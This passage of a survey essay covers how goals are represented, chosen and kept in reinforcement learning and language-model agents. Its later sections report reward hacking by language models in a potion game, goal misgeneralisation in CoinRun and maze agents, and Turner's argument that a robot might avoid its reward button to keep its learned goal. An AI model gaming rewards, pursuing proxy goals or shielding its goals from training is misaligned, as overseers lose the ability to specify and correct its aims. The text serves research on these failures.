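If $R_g$ depends only on the current state or transition, the pair $(z_g, R_g)$ cannot express any goal that needs memory, such as always going in the same direction. Choosing the right embedding can sometimes produce the behavior anyway. "Always go left" is expressible, and so are the other three directions, so an agent can pick one of the four embeddings and keep it. The agent then always goes in the same direction, but the goal of doing so lies in whatever picks the embedding and holds it fixed. Similarly, a controller can send the agent to (3,1) and then switch the embedding to (1,3), but neither embedding represents the goal of visiting both in that order.

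The more direct solution is to let $R_g$ score whole trajectories. This is compatible with Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal as constraints on one or more consecutive states. The pair can then express any goal that meets the first four conditions, but it still cannot express the power limit or incomparable values.

The theorem also concerns the discount factor $\gamma(t)$, which isn't part of the pair. In Bowling and colleagues' account, the preferences determine both the discount factor and the reward. Two Agent57 codes with the same novelty weight but different discount factors can therefore express different preferences, which supports counting them as different goals.

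However, an agent does not have a goal just because a reward function can express it. The rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* implies that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some Markov reward, such as 0 for doing what the policy does and −1 for anything else. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour, because an agent could then achieve its goal simply by executing the policy that defines it. A reward over whole trajectories can express even more, but may be far too large to write down. The languages below restrict such rewards to ones that can be written compactly.

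### Temporal logic and reward machines

*Linear temporal logic* adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until".

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter (2,2) | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(2,2)$ |
| Stay in the top row | $\mathbf{G}\,\text{top}$ |
| Visit (3,1) and then (1,3) | $\mathbf{F}\,\big((3,1) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,(1,3)\big)$ |
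| Keep out of (1,3) until reaching (3,1) | $\neg(1,3)\ \mathbf{U}\ (3,1)$ |

A formula is true or false of a whole run, so it distinguishes success from failure but doesn't rank failures or specify how much speed matters. A finite walk can confirm an $\mathbf{F}$ goal but not refute it, since the agent might still succeed later. The reverse holds for a $\mathbf{G}$ goal, which the agent might still violate later.

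A *reward machine*, the structured reward function that Toro Icarte and colleagues propose, supplies the numbers. It is a small diagram of states and arrows that runs alongside the environment. Events such as entering a cell move it from one state to another, and each arrow can pay a reward. The ordered errand needs this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enter (3,1) | Halfway | 0 |
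| Halfway | Enter (1,3) | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged. The states "start" and "halfway" are the two values of the memory bit. The goal of entering (3,3) twice also needs three states, and a task that fails if the agent does the steps in the wrong order needs an extra state for failure. An agent that can read the machine can score a single transition as if it had happened in each machine state, just as it can rescore a walk for every goal.

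A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. No reward machine can check whether an agent has visited (3,1) exactly as often as (1,3) when the walk can be arbitrarily long. Abel and Ho equate the expressive power of reward machines with that of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, which have the same limitation.

### Goals as programs

Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that turning every goal directly into a reward function suits neither people who want to give goals to machines nor agents that set their own. In their talk *Goals in RL*, they ask for goal representations that can be abstract, extend over time, combine with each other and connect to what the agent observes. They write that reward functions "compose mathematically, not semantically". In the earlier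 grid example, adding a reward for (3,1) to a reward for (1,3) doesn't produce the goal of visiting both, because the agent can collect the first reward forever.

An alternative is to write goals as programs. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) tried this with goals that people invented. Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and made up a single-player game with a scoring system. They described the set-up, play and scoring in their own words, and could try the game and revise it. The researchers removed duplicates and games that broke the rules or were too unclear or complex, which left 98 games.

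They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program lists which events to look for and how to score them. For example, a program describes throwing a ball into a bin as a moment when the player holds the ball, then a stretch when the ball moves and nobody holds it, then a moment when it lies still in the bin. An interpreter modelled on reward machines runs the program on a recording of someone playing and outputs a score.

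The programs often reused the same building blocks. Of 126 different ones, the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while half appeared only once. Participants also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues next built a model that invents games. It has two parts:

1. A *fitness function* scores how human-like a program is, as a weighted sum of 89 features such as its size, redundant conditions and whether anyone had ever done what it asks. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part, and trained the function to score the originals higher.
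2. A search procedure changes and recombines programs. It keeps the fittest one it has found in each of 2,000 categories, such as games with a certain number of throwing and stacking elements. It starts from random programs, not human games.

A hundred people then rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. GPT-4 had turned all the programs into English, so the raters couldn't tell them apart by writing style. Ratings of generated games from categories that also contained a human game did not differ significantly from ratings of human games on any of seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like the games were. The raters found generated games from categories without a human game harder to understand, less fun and less human-like.

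Raters agreed little with each other, so the lack of a difference is only moderate evidence that the first group of generated games is as good as the human ones. Games with higher fitness also tended to be rated less creative, which suggests that the fitness function gives higher scores to typical games.

The study shows that programs can capture many goals that a test on a single state can't. It doesn't show that all human goals produce scores, since the instructions required a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues point out that one can score any goal by rewarding its achievement, but they say it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school".

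Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 more goals in a game where players launch a ball. One participant awarded 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyor belts without hitting a portal and 10 for landing it in the top bin, and deducted 5 for hitting the portal. This goal contains a sequence, a final state and something to avoid. The paper also uses its reward-producing programs to calculate which of several possible goals makes a player's shots most likely.

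### Form and content

Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form, which is the reward function, formula or program, from its content, which is the preference it expresses. The two theorems concern preferences that a given form can't express.

A designer may choose a less expressive language for goals because it makes planning or learning easier. Markov rewards express less than programs do, but they work with the Bellman equation, so an agent can calculate values one step at a time. Programs, however, are easier to take apart and recombine.

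A language for goals should also allow simple goals to form complex ones, as words form sentences. Abel and Ho use a rat to show why it matters what one combines. With goal A, the rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, so its best path bends towards the blue piece on the way to the big one. With goal B, it wants the big piece and a small pink one, and its path bends the other way. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals first and then planning produces a path that collects all three:

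$$\pi^*_A \oplus \pi^*_B \neq \pi^*_{A \oplus B}$$

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

Combining values instead of paths can fail in the same way. Suppose the grid agent ends an episode by choosing "stay" and earns 1 if its cell satisfies the goal. Goal A accepts (1,2) or (2,1), and goal B accepts (1,3) or (2,1). Only (2,1) satisfies both.

An agent at (2,2) might pursue "A and B" by giving each action the lower of its values for A and B. Moving left then looks best, because (1,2) satisfies A and is next to (1,3), which satisfies B. After that move, the agent alternates between (1,3) and (1,2) forever without satisfying both goals at once.

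Tasse and colleagues (2020) avoid this by learning a separate value for every possible end state. The agent then compares A and B for the same cell. Ending in (1,2) is good for A and worthless for B, so the lower value is 0, while (2,1) is good for both. The operations on the final rewards are simple:

$$R_{A \wedge B} = \min(R_A, R_B), \qquad R_{A \vee B} = \max(R_A, R_B), \qquad R_{\neg A} = 1 - R_A$$

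Once the agent has learned these values for A and B, it can pursue any of their 16 logical combinations without further training, except the one that no cell satisfies.

The guarantee assumes that actions have deterministic results, and that all the goals share the same environment and differ only in the reward at the end of an episode, which takes one of two values. Abel and Ho call these assumptions minor, but Colas and colleagues note that the method seems limited to goals that specify target features of a state.

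That limit matters for goals that extend over time. If A is "end in (3,1)" and B is "end in (1,3)", "A and B" is impossible because the agent can't end in two cells. Someone who asks for both probably wants the agent to visit both. In temporal logic, that goal is $\mathbf{F}\,(3,1) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,(1,3)$, and a reward machine can track it with one bit for each cell. The agent can visit the cells in either order and finish when both bits are 1.

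## Choosing a goal and staying committed to it

An agent that can visit (3,1) and (1,3) in either order has to decide where to go first. From (2,2), both cells are two moves away, so the reward doesn't favour either. To simplify, suppose the agent needs to reach only one of them. It sets off towards (3,1), but a gust of wind blows it the other way, into (1,2). Now (1,3) is one move away and (3,1) is three, so an agent that maximises reward goes to (1,3). A person might still go to (3,1) because she had already chosen it.

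Elliot and Fryer's definition makes this kind of commitment part of having a goal. What would an agent need in order to behave as she does?

### What commitment adds to wanting

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to spend July in Rome and also want to spend it in Oslo, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she settles on Rome, she works out how to get there and turns down a July job in Oslo because it conflicts with the plan. Her intention also has what Bratman calls inertia, so she doesn't reopen the question whenever she sees a cheap flight to Oslo.

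She can still change her mind, for instance if the airline goes on strike. On Bratman's account, people mostly follow habits about when to reconsider. Such a habit is reasonable if it serves them well over time, even if it sometimes makes them miss a better option.

*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes two benefits of commitment. It saves people from deliberating again at every step, and it makes them predictable to others and to themselves. The traveller can book a museum in Rome today because she can count on being there in July.

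An intention also specifies more than a desire does about how the outcome should come about. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Tom wants his uncle dead and intends to poison him. On his way to buy the poison, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. This fulfills his desire but not his intention. A reward function that scores only the final state would count the accident as a success.

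Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's theory into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their system, an agent has a *persistent goal* that $p$ if

- it believes that $p$ is not true yet,
- it has the goal that $p$ will be true later, and
- it won't drop this goal until it believes that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be.

If the windblown agent has the persistent goal of reaching (3,1), it keeps going because it can still get there. But it would also keep going if (3,1) were a thousand moves away and (1,3) only one. Cohen and Levesque call such commitment fanatical. They also define a goal that persists relative to a condition $q$, so that the agent may drop the goal once it stops believing $q$. If $q$ is "no other target is closer", a single gust is enough to make the agent give up on (3,1). For the agent to ignore a saving of two moves but not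 one of a thousand, someone has to write a threshold into $q$.

### Two equally good restaurants

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people commit in this way without prompting. Participants steered a hungry character across a 15 by 15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. The instructions asked them to get there quickly and in as few steps as possible, and didn't mention intentions. For comparison, the researchers ran a reward-maximising model on the same maps. The model was a Markov decision process with random noise in its choices.

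In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds each. They knew that the character had a 10% chance of drifting off course at every step. In the last round, the researchers caused a drift on purpose. As soon as a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the character slipped one cell in the opposite direction. As with the gust of wind in the grid, switching would now save two steps, but 35 of the 50 players (70%) still went to their original restaurant, compared with none of 50 runs of the model. The effect size, Cramér's φ, was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all rounds, players who took longer to reveal a destination were more likely to stick to it, with each extra step multiplying the odds by 1.22.

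Cheng and colleagues call this *goal perseverance*. They also looked for *self-binding*, which means limiting one's own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. At certain crossroads, one path led to a single restaurant, while an equally short path kept both restaurants within reach. Twenty participants each met 240 such crossroads. When a crossroads came four steps into the journey, they took the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time, whereas the model favoured neither path.

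This effect also appeared online, though less strongly. At crossroads four steps into the journey, 31 participants chose the single-restaurant path 64% of the time. At crossroads at the start, the figure was only 34%, so people who hadn't yet had time to decide preferred to keep their options open. Another 30 participants saw the same walls with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths kept both options open. They showed no clear preference, which suggests that the layout of the walls didn't cause the effect.

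The last experiment tested whether people commit to a later goal while still pursuing an earlier one. Twenty participants collected dots in a game like Pac-Man, with two dots on the screen at any time. When a player reached one dot, it disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere. If people had already planned to go to the remaining dot next, they should prefer it to the new one. When the two dots were equally far away, participants chose the old one about 57% of the time (odds of 1.34 to 1). They chose the old dot in 17% of trials when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot in 4% of trials when the new dot was further away (Cohen's *d* = 1.07, a difference of about one standard deviation).

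These commitments have limits. Persevering took the players two extra key presses, and in the Pac-Man game they usually went to the nearer dot. The comparison with the model is also limited, because the model has one reward function that rewards reaching either restaurant, so it never has the goal of reaching a particular one. The results show that maximising a combined reward doesn't produce commitment, but a goal-conditioned agent might behave differently.

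One explanation for the human behaviour is that keeping a plan takes less mental effort than making a new one. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because some of their maps had no walls and needed hardly any planning. They suggest that people act partly as if an observer needed to read their intentions.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues examined this idea in a 2025 follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, by repeating the drift experiment in four settings with 50 people in each.

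| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Alongside a reinforcement-learning agent they believed was a person | 88% |
| Alongside another person | 92% |
| With someone in the room reading a book | 86% |

Compared with playing alone, the effect sizes (φ) were 0.36, 0.41 and 0.33. The figure for playing alone is lower than the original 70%, but the difference could be due to chance. Playing with another player also affected which goal people chose. In the shared games, the two players ended up at different restaurants about two thirds of the time, although the instructions said it didn't matter if they chose the same one.

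In *GOALIATH*, Hommel (2021) notes strong evidence that people who report being committed to a goal perform better, especially on difficult tasks, but writes that "we lack a mechanistic understanding how commitment works". In Hommel's theory, a goal is a loose collection of criteria, such as "edible" or "fast", which compete to select an action. Hommel tentatively suggests that the criteria people are committed to become part of how they represent themselves. Because people perceive themselves whenever they are awake, these criteria would stay active, which could explain why someone who grew up in an ambitious family keeps striving for achievement. It is less clear from this account when a person should give up a goal.

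### How an autotelic agent chooses its goals

Artificial agents that set their own goals have a much simpler way of holding on to them. Colas and colleagues give a general training loop for these autotelic agents:

1. Observe the starting state.
2. Sample a goal embedding $z_g$.
3. Act for one episode with the policy for $z_g$, and store the transitions.
4. Draw a batch of stored transitions and apply hindsight relabelling.
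5. Score them with the agent's own reward function, $R_\mathcal{G}(s,a,s' \mid z_g)$.
6. Update the policy. More advanced agents also update their goal embeddings, their reward function and the rule for sampling goals.

The simplest sampling rule is to pick goals at random, but then the agent spends much of its time on goals it has already mastered or can't achieve. Researchers have tried several alternatives. The following made-up record of an agent's attempts at five goals shows how they differ.

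| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Attempts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mastered | 100% | 100% | 200 |
| B: depends on a coin flip | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| C: improving | 10% | 30% | 60 |
| D: impossible | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| E: partly forgotten | 90% | 60% | 100 |

One rule favours goals of *intermediate difficulty*. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to propose goals that the agent currently reaches sometimes but not always. This avoids A and D, but an agent that looks for success rates near 50% will choose B, where practice can't help.

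A rule based on *novelty* favours what the agent has rarely tried or seen. Here it would choose D until repeated failures made D familiar. Novelty helps an agent find new possibilities, but some new things are impossible to control.

*Learning progress* is the change in the success rate:

$$LP_g = \left|\,p_g^{\text{now}} - p_g^{\text{before}}\right|$$

This gives 0.3 for E, 0.2 for C and 0 for the others. The CURIOUS agent (Colas et al., 2019) uses the absolute value of learning progress so that it also returns to goals it is forgetting. An agent that follows learning progress avoids the coin flip, but it has to estimate that progress from noisy results and can't detect progress on a goal it hasn't tried. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving.

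### Making up new goals

With these rules, an agent chooses among goals it can already represent. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues present IMAGINE, an agent that composes new goals. It explores a simulated room with animals, plants and furniture, while a simulated partner describes what the agent achieves. From these descriptions, the agent learns which words can replace each other. If it has received the descriptions "grasp cat", "grasp plant" and "grow cat", it can make up the goal "grow plant" and practise it.

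In this room, animals grow when they get food or water, but plants grow only with water. An agent that has only grown animals may therefore bring food to a plant. Its learned reward function can still detect when a plant grows, so the agent learns to bring water instead by practising the imagined goal of growing a plant. Combining words in the same way can also produce "grow lamp", which the agent can never achieve.

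Language models can propose a much wider range of goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* describes the hope that they have absorbed human notions of what is interesting from their training data. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) keeps notes for later runs but still tends to keep proposing similar tasks. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), language models come up with research ideas, run the experiments and write the papers.

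*MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses how a language-model agent chooses among many given instructions. The agent learns to predict its success at each one and estimates its learning progress from how these predictions change over time. Because similar instructions get similar predictions, it can also estimate its progress on instructions it hasn't practised recently.

The hope about human interests may not be justified. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked people and an older model, GPT-4o, to come up with tasks, and GPT-4o's were less social, less physical and more abstract.

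### What keeps the goal in place

An autotelic agent keeps pursuing the same goal throughout an episode, regardless of how it picked that goal, because the loop samples the goal embedding $z_g$ only once per episode. Neither $z_g$ nor the reward function $R_g$ determines how long the agent should pursue the goal.

Whether an agent stays committed to a goal depends on how often it samples goals, not on the goal embedding and reward function $(z_g, R_g)$. In a corridor with one goal ten steps to the left of the agent's starting point and another ten steps to the right, an agent that flips a coin once to choose its goal arrives in ten steps. An agent that flips the coin again before every step wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average to reach either goal. Both agents always step towards their current goal, and they differ only in how often they sample, since they have the same goal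 embeddings, reward functions and policy.

A defender of the pair could reply that a fixed embedding is enough for commitment. It saves the agent from deliberating again and makes its behaviour predictable, as commitment does for people. A goal-conditioned agent on its way to (3,1) will carry on after the gust of wind, just as most of the players did. The schedule also resembles one of the habits of not reconsidering that Bratman describes.

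Cheng and colleagues discuss almost exactly this proposal, a model that picks one of its desires at random and sticks to it. They agree that it can reproduce goal perseverance to some extent, but point out that it can't explain self-binding. If the embedding can't change, both paths at the crossroads reach the goal equally well, so the agent has no reason to avoid the one that keeps the other restaurant within reach. But the players behaved as if they might change their minds and wanted to prevent it.

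People's commitment also varies with circumstances. The players persisted more when they had taken longer to decide and when they had company, and in the Pac-Man game they were more willing to abandon the old dot when the new one was much closer. The schedule applies the same level of commitment to every goal, whatever the alternatives.

It can also drop a goal too late or too early by Cohen and Levesque's standard. An agent that samples "grow lamp" will pursue it until the episode ends, even with plenty of evidence that lamps don't grow. An agent one step from its goal when time runs out will get a new goal in the next episode, although it could still have achieved the old one.

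A fixed embedding gives the agent persistence, but commitment in Bratman's sense is resistance to reconsidering, and this agent never gets the chance to reconsider. If the sampler is counted as part of the agent, as Colas and colleagues do when they interpret Agent57 as autotelic, then the persistence comes from the agent itself, but it is still not part of the goal as the formula defines it.

### Goal choice as a decision problem

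Gershman proposes giving the agent a second decision problem, in which the actions are choices of goals. Its state is a pair

$$m = (g, \omega)$$

where $g$ is the current goal and $\omega$ describes the agent itself, for instance what it has learned so far. A *meta-policy* $\tilde{\pi}(g' \mid m)$ chooses the next goal $g'$. The agent alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it. A *subjective function* is the value function of this second problem, so it measures how worthwhile a goal is for this particular agent.

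Using the ordinary value for this purpose would work badly. In the grid, an agent at (1,1) would choose to stay there or to step to (2,1), since these goals have the highest value, and it would never bother with (1,2). Gershman therefore suggests *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the surprises the agent will get on the way. A surprise is the difference between how well things turn out and what the agent predicted. When the agent's estimates stay fixed during the attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and what remains is

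$$U_g^\pi(s) = V_g^\pi(s) - \hat{V}_g^\pi(s)$$

Here $V$ is the true value of pursuing $g$ with the current policy, and $\hat{V}$ is the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the agent has just become able to walk from (1,1) to (1,2), which has a true value of 0.656, but its estimate is still 0. Then $U$ is 0.656. For (2,1), whose true and estimated values are both 1, $U$ is 0. $U$ is also 0 for an impossible goal whose estimated value is 0. As the agent learns the value of reaching (1,2), $U$ for that goal falls to 0, and the agent moves on to another goal.

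When the agent is overconfident, the rule can make it avoid a goal whose pursuit would correct its estimate. For example, if it expects 0.9 from (1,2), the score is −0.244, and the agent avoids that goal. Gershman links this to people who avoid information that might disappoint them. The rule is also hard to apply because the agent doesn't know $V$, so it has to predict which goals will surprise it. Gershman says the framework isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

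Separating the two decisions makes planning easier, because the agent considers only one goal at a time. But Gershman points out that it may *perseverate*, or keep pursuing a goal with poor prospects. People do this too, and Gershman suggests it may be useful when many goals compete for attention, when thinking takes a lot of effort or when rewards are rare.

Whether the agent perseverates depends on how often it chooses. If it chooses again only after finishing, it can get stuck. If it chooses at every step, small changes in its estimates can send it back and forth as in the corridor. But Gershman's formalism has room for something in between, because the state $m$ includes the current goal. The meta-policy could therefore treat the current goal differently from the alternatives, for example by switching only if another goal is better by some margin $c$:

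$$\text{switch from } g \text{ to } g' \text{ only if } \; W_{g'} - W_g > c$$

$W$ can be any score the agent uses to compare goals, such as the ordinary value. With that value and a margin of 0.2, the agent carries on to (3,1) after the gust of wind, because (1,3) is worth 1 and (3,1) is worth 0.81. If (3,1) were six moves away, it would be worth only 0.59, and the agent would switch. This looks more like commitment than a fixed embedding does, since the agent can reconsider but needs a good enough reason. Gershman doesn't propose this margin, and it wouldn't produce self-binding by itself. The margin would also belong to the meta-policy, so the pair would still not contain the commitment.

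### Goals that language models choose and keep

When a language model chooses a goal afresh on every turn, no schedule keeps the goal fixed, so any commitment to it comes from how the model responds to the record of its earlier choices. Molinaro and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people in a potion-brewing game.

The game had six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. At the end, people and models took a surprise test on all six potions. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes. Each model played 50 times, and the table gives averages.

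| Player | Correct during the 144 rounds | Correct in the final test | Chose the same potion as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe that worked and kept making it, so they did well in the rounds and badly in the test. Claude also kept choosing the same potion, but usually without finding its recipe. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people did. Gemini came closest to people in how often it switched, but the amount it learned varied less from run to run than it did from person to person.

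Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt presented a game about creating potions and didn't ask the player to learn every recipe. Still, people explored even though they had no more reason to than the models did.

A lack of reasoning didn't cause the difference. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, but when the researchers asked it to think step by step, it repeated its previous potion even more often, 98% of the time. The difference also remained when GPT-5.4 played the game in a web browser, as people had. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice 84% of the time, and tended to do so whether or not its recipe worked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may choose differently.

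Repeatedly making the same potion doesn't necessarily show commitment, because nothing made the other potions more attractive. In an appendix, Molinaro and colleagues therefore report a second game, from a 2024 study of goal commitment by Holton and colleagues. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. Each turn offers different amounts of each animal. Switching to another animal empties the net, but the offers sometimes change so much that it is worth starting again.

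The *indifference point* is how much better switching must be than persisting for a player to be equally likely to do either. It is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who gives up too early.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
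| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not reported |

This comes close to measuring the margin $c$. People and GPT-5 both have margins that are too large for the game. Qwen3's margin is similar to people's, but Qwen3 filled fewer nets, partly because it more often switched to an animal that wasn't the best one available. Gemini resembled people on all three of the paper's measures, but the data from the original experiment were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

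Claude abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, this is almost perfect persistence, because a player can always fill the current net eventually. But a model that simply repeats its last answer could behave the same way. To distinguish persistence from repetition, one would have to test whether the player switches when another animal offers a large enough advantage, as the people who collected dots did.

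## Whether a trained agent has the goal it was given

After training, engineers usually discard the reward function and run the policy on only the current state and a goal embedding. The pair $(z_g, R_g)$ doesn't determine what goal the trained agent has. The embedding can keep the meaning the reward function gave it only if the policy learned to use it that way, and training doesn't guarantee this.

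Suppose engineers train the grid agent on all nine goals and, to help visitors follow along, paint the goal cell red in every episode. If the agent can see colours, a policy that walks to the red cell and ignores the embedding earns as much reward as one that uses the embedding. After training, someone gives the agent the code for (3,3) but leaves the paint on (1,2), and the agent walks to (1,2). There are now three candidates for its goal:

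- The *specified goal* is the one that the reward function scored under this embedding: reaching (3,3).
- The *learned goal* is the one that the policy pursues when it receives this embedding: reaching the red cell.
- The *inferred goal* is the one that an observer concludes from the behaviour. After a single walk, that might be reaching (1,2), whatever its colour.

Relabelling the embeddings was harmless because the reward function and the policy changed together, but here the policy no longer matches the reward function. Requiring that the embedding influence behaviour doesn't help much either. The embedding doesn't influence this agent's behaviour, so under that requirement the agent would have no goal, even though it seeks out the red cell wherever it is.

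### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game that generates a new level for every episode. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

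Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained on. If it got stuck or died instead, that would be a capability failure. Unlike the robots that exploited flawed judges, the CoinRun agent has a correct reward function but scores poorly on it.

The coin did have some effect. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it less often than they calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

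The agent's behaviour in the training levels fits both "run right" and "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "run right". But the agent's critic, the part that estimates values during training, gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The policy and the critic therefore ended up with different goals, even though they learned from the same rewards. Anyone who recovered a reward function from the critic would get one that the policy doesn't follow.

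In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward during training never had to distinguish colour from shape, so the specified goal was incomplete, and we can't call the choice a mistake without knowing what the designer meant.

In a third experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys, which was only a means to the specified goal, had become part of the goal the agent learned.

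### Later demonstrations

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history shapes the goal it learns. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

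Nothing in training required these choices to make sense together, but mostly they did. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For example, a difference of 1 between the scores means the agent picks the higher-scoring object 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

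The agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even if the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same reward function but have different learned goals.

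These agents received no separate goal embedding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is closer to the case of an agent with an instruction, since its language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square specified in the prompt. When the grid also contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

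The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that the instruction didn't fully suppress this association. The effect is mild, since the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs in the first of these grids. The model still seems to pursue the specified goal, with a weaker tendency to go for keys as well.

Agents that propose their own intermediate targets can also go wrong by proposing invalid ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates this to goal misgeneralisation and argues that a component that estimates feasibility can reduce the problem by rejecting infeasible targets.

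Changing the training objective may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising the average reward with minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could have got. Suppose 98% of levels have the coin at the end, and finding it is worth 1. An agent that always runs right averages at least 0.98, so training that only approximately maximises the average might stop there. But its regret is close to 1 on a level where it misses the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find a policy that minimised the largest regret.

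### Is reward the goal?

The agents in these experiments learned to pursue things that correlated with reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect a more capable agent to pursue reward itself just because training maximises it. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward.

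Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot earns reward while its network is doing things like recognising rubbish and steering towards it.
2. Training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions.
3. Thoughts about the button get stronger only if they were already helping to choose those actions, and early in training they probably weren't.
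4. So the robot comes to care about putting rubbish away.
5. If it later works out what the button does, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

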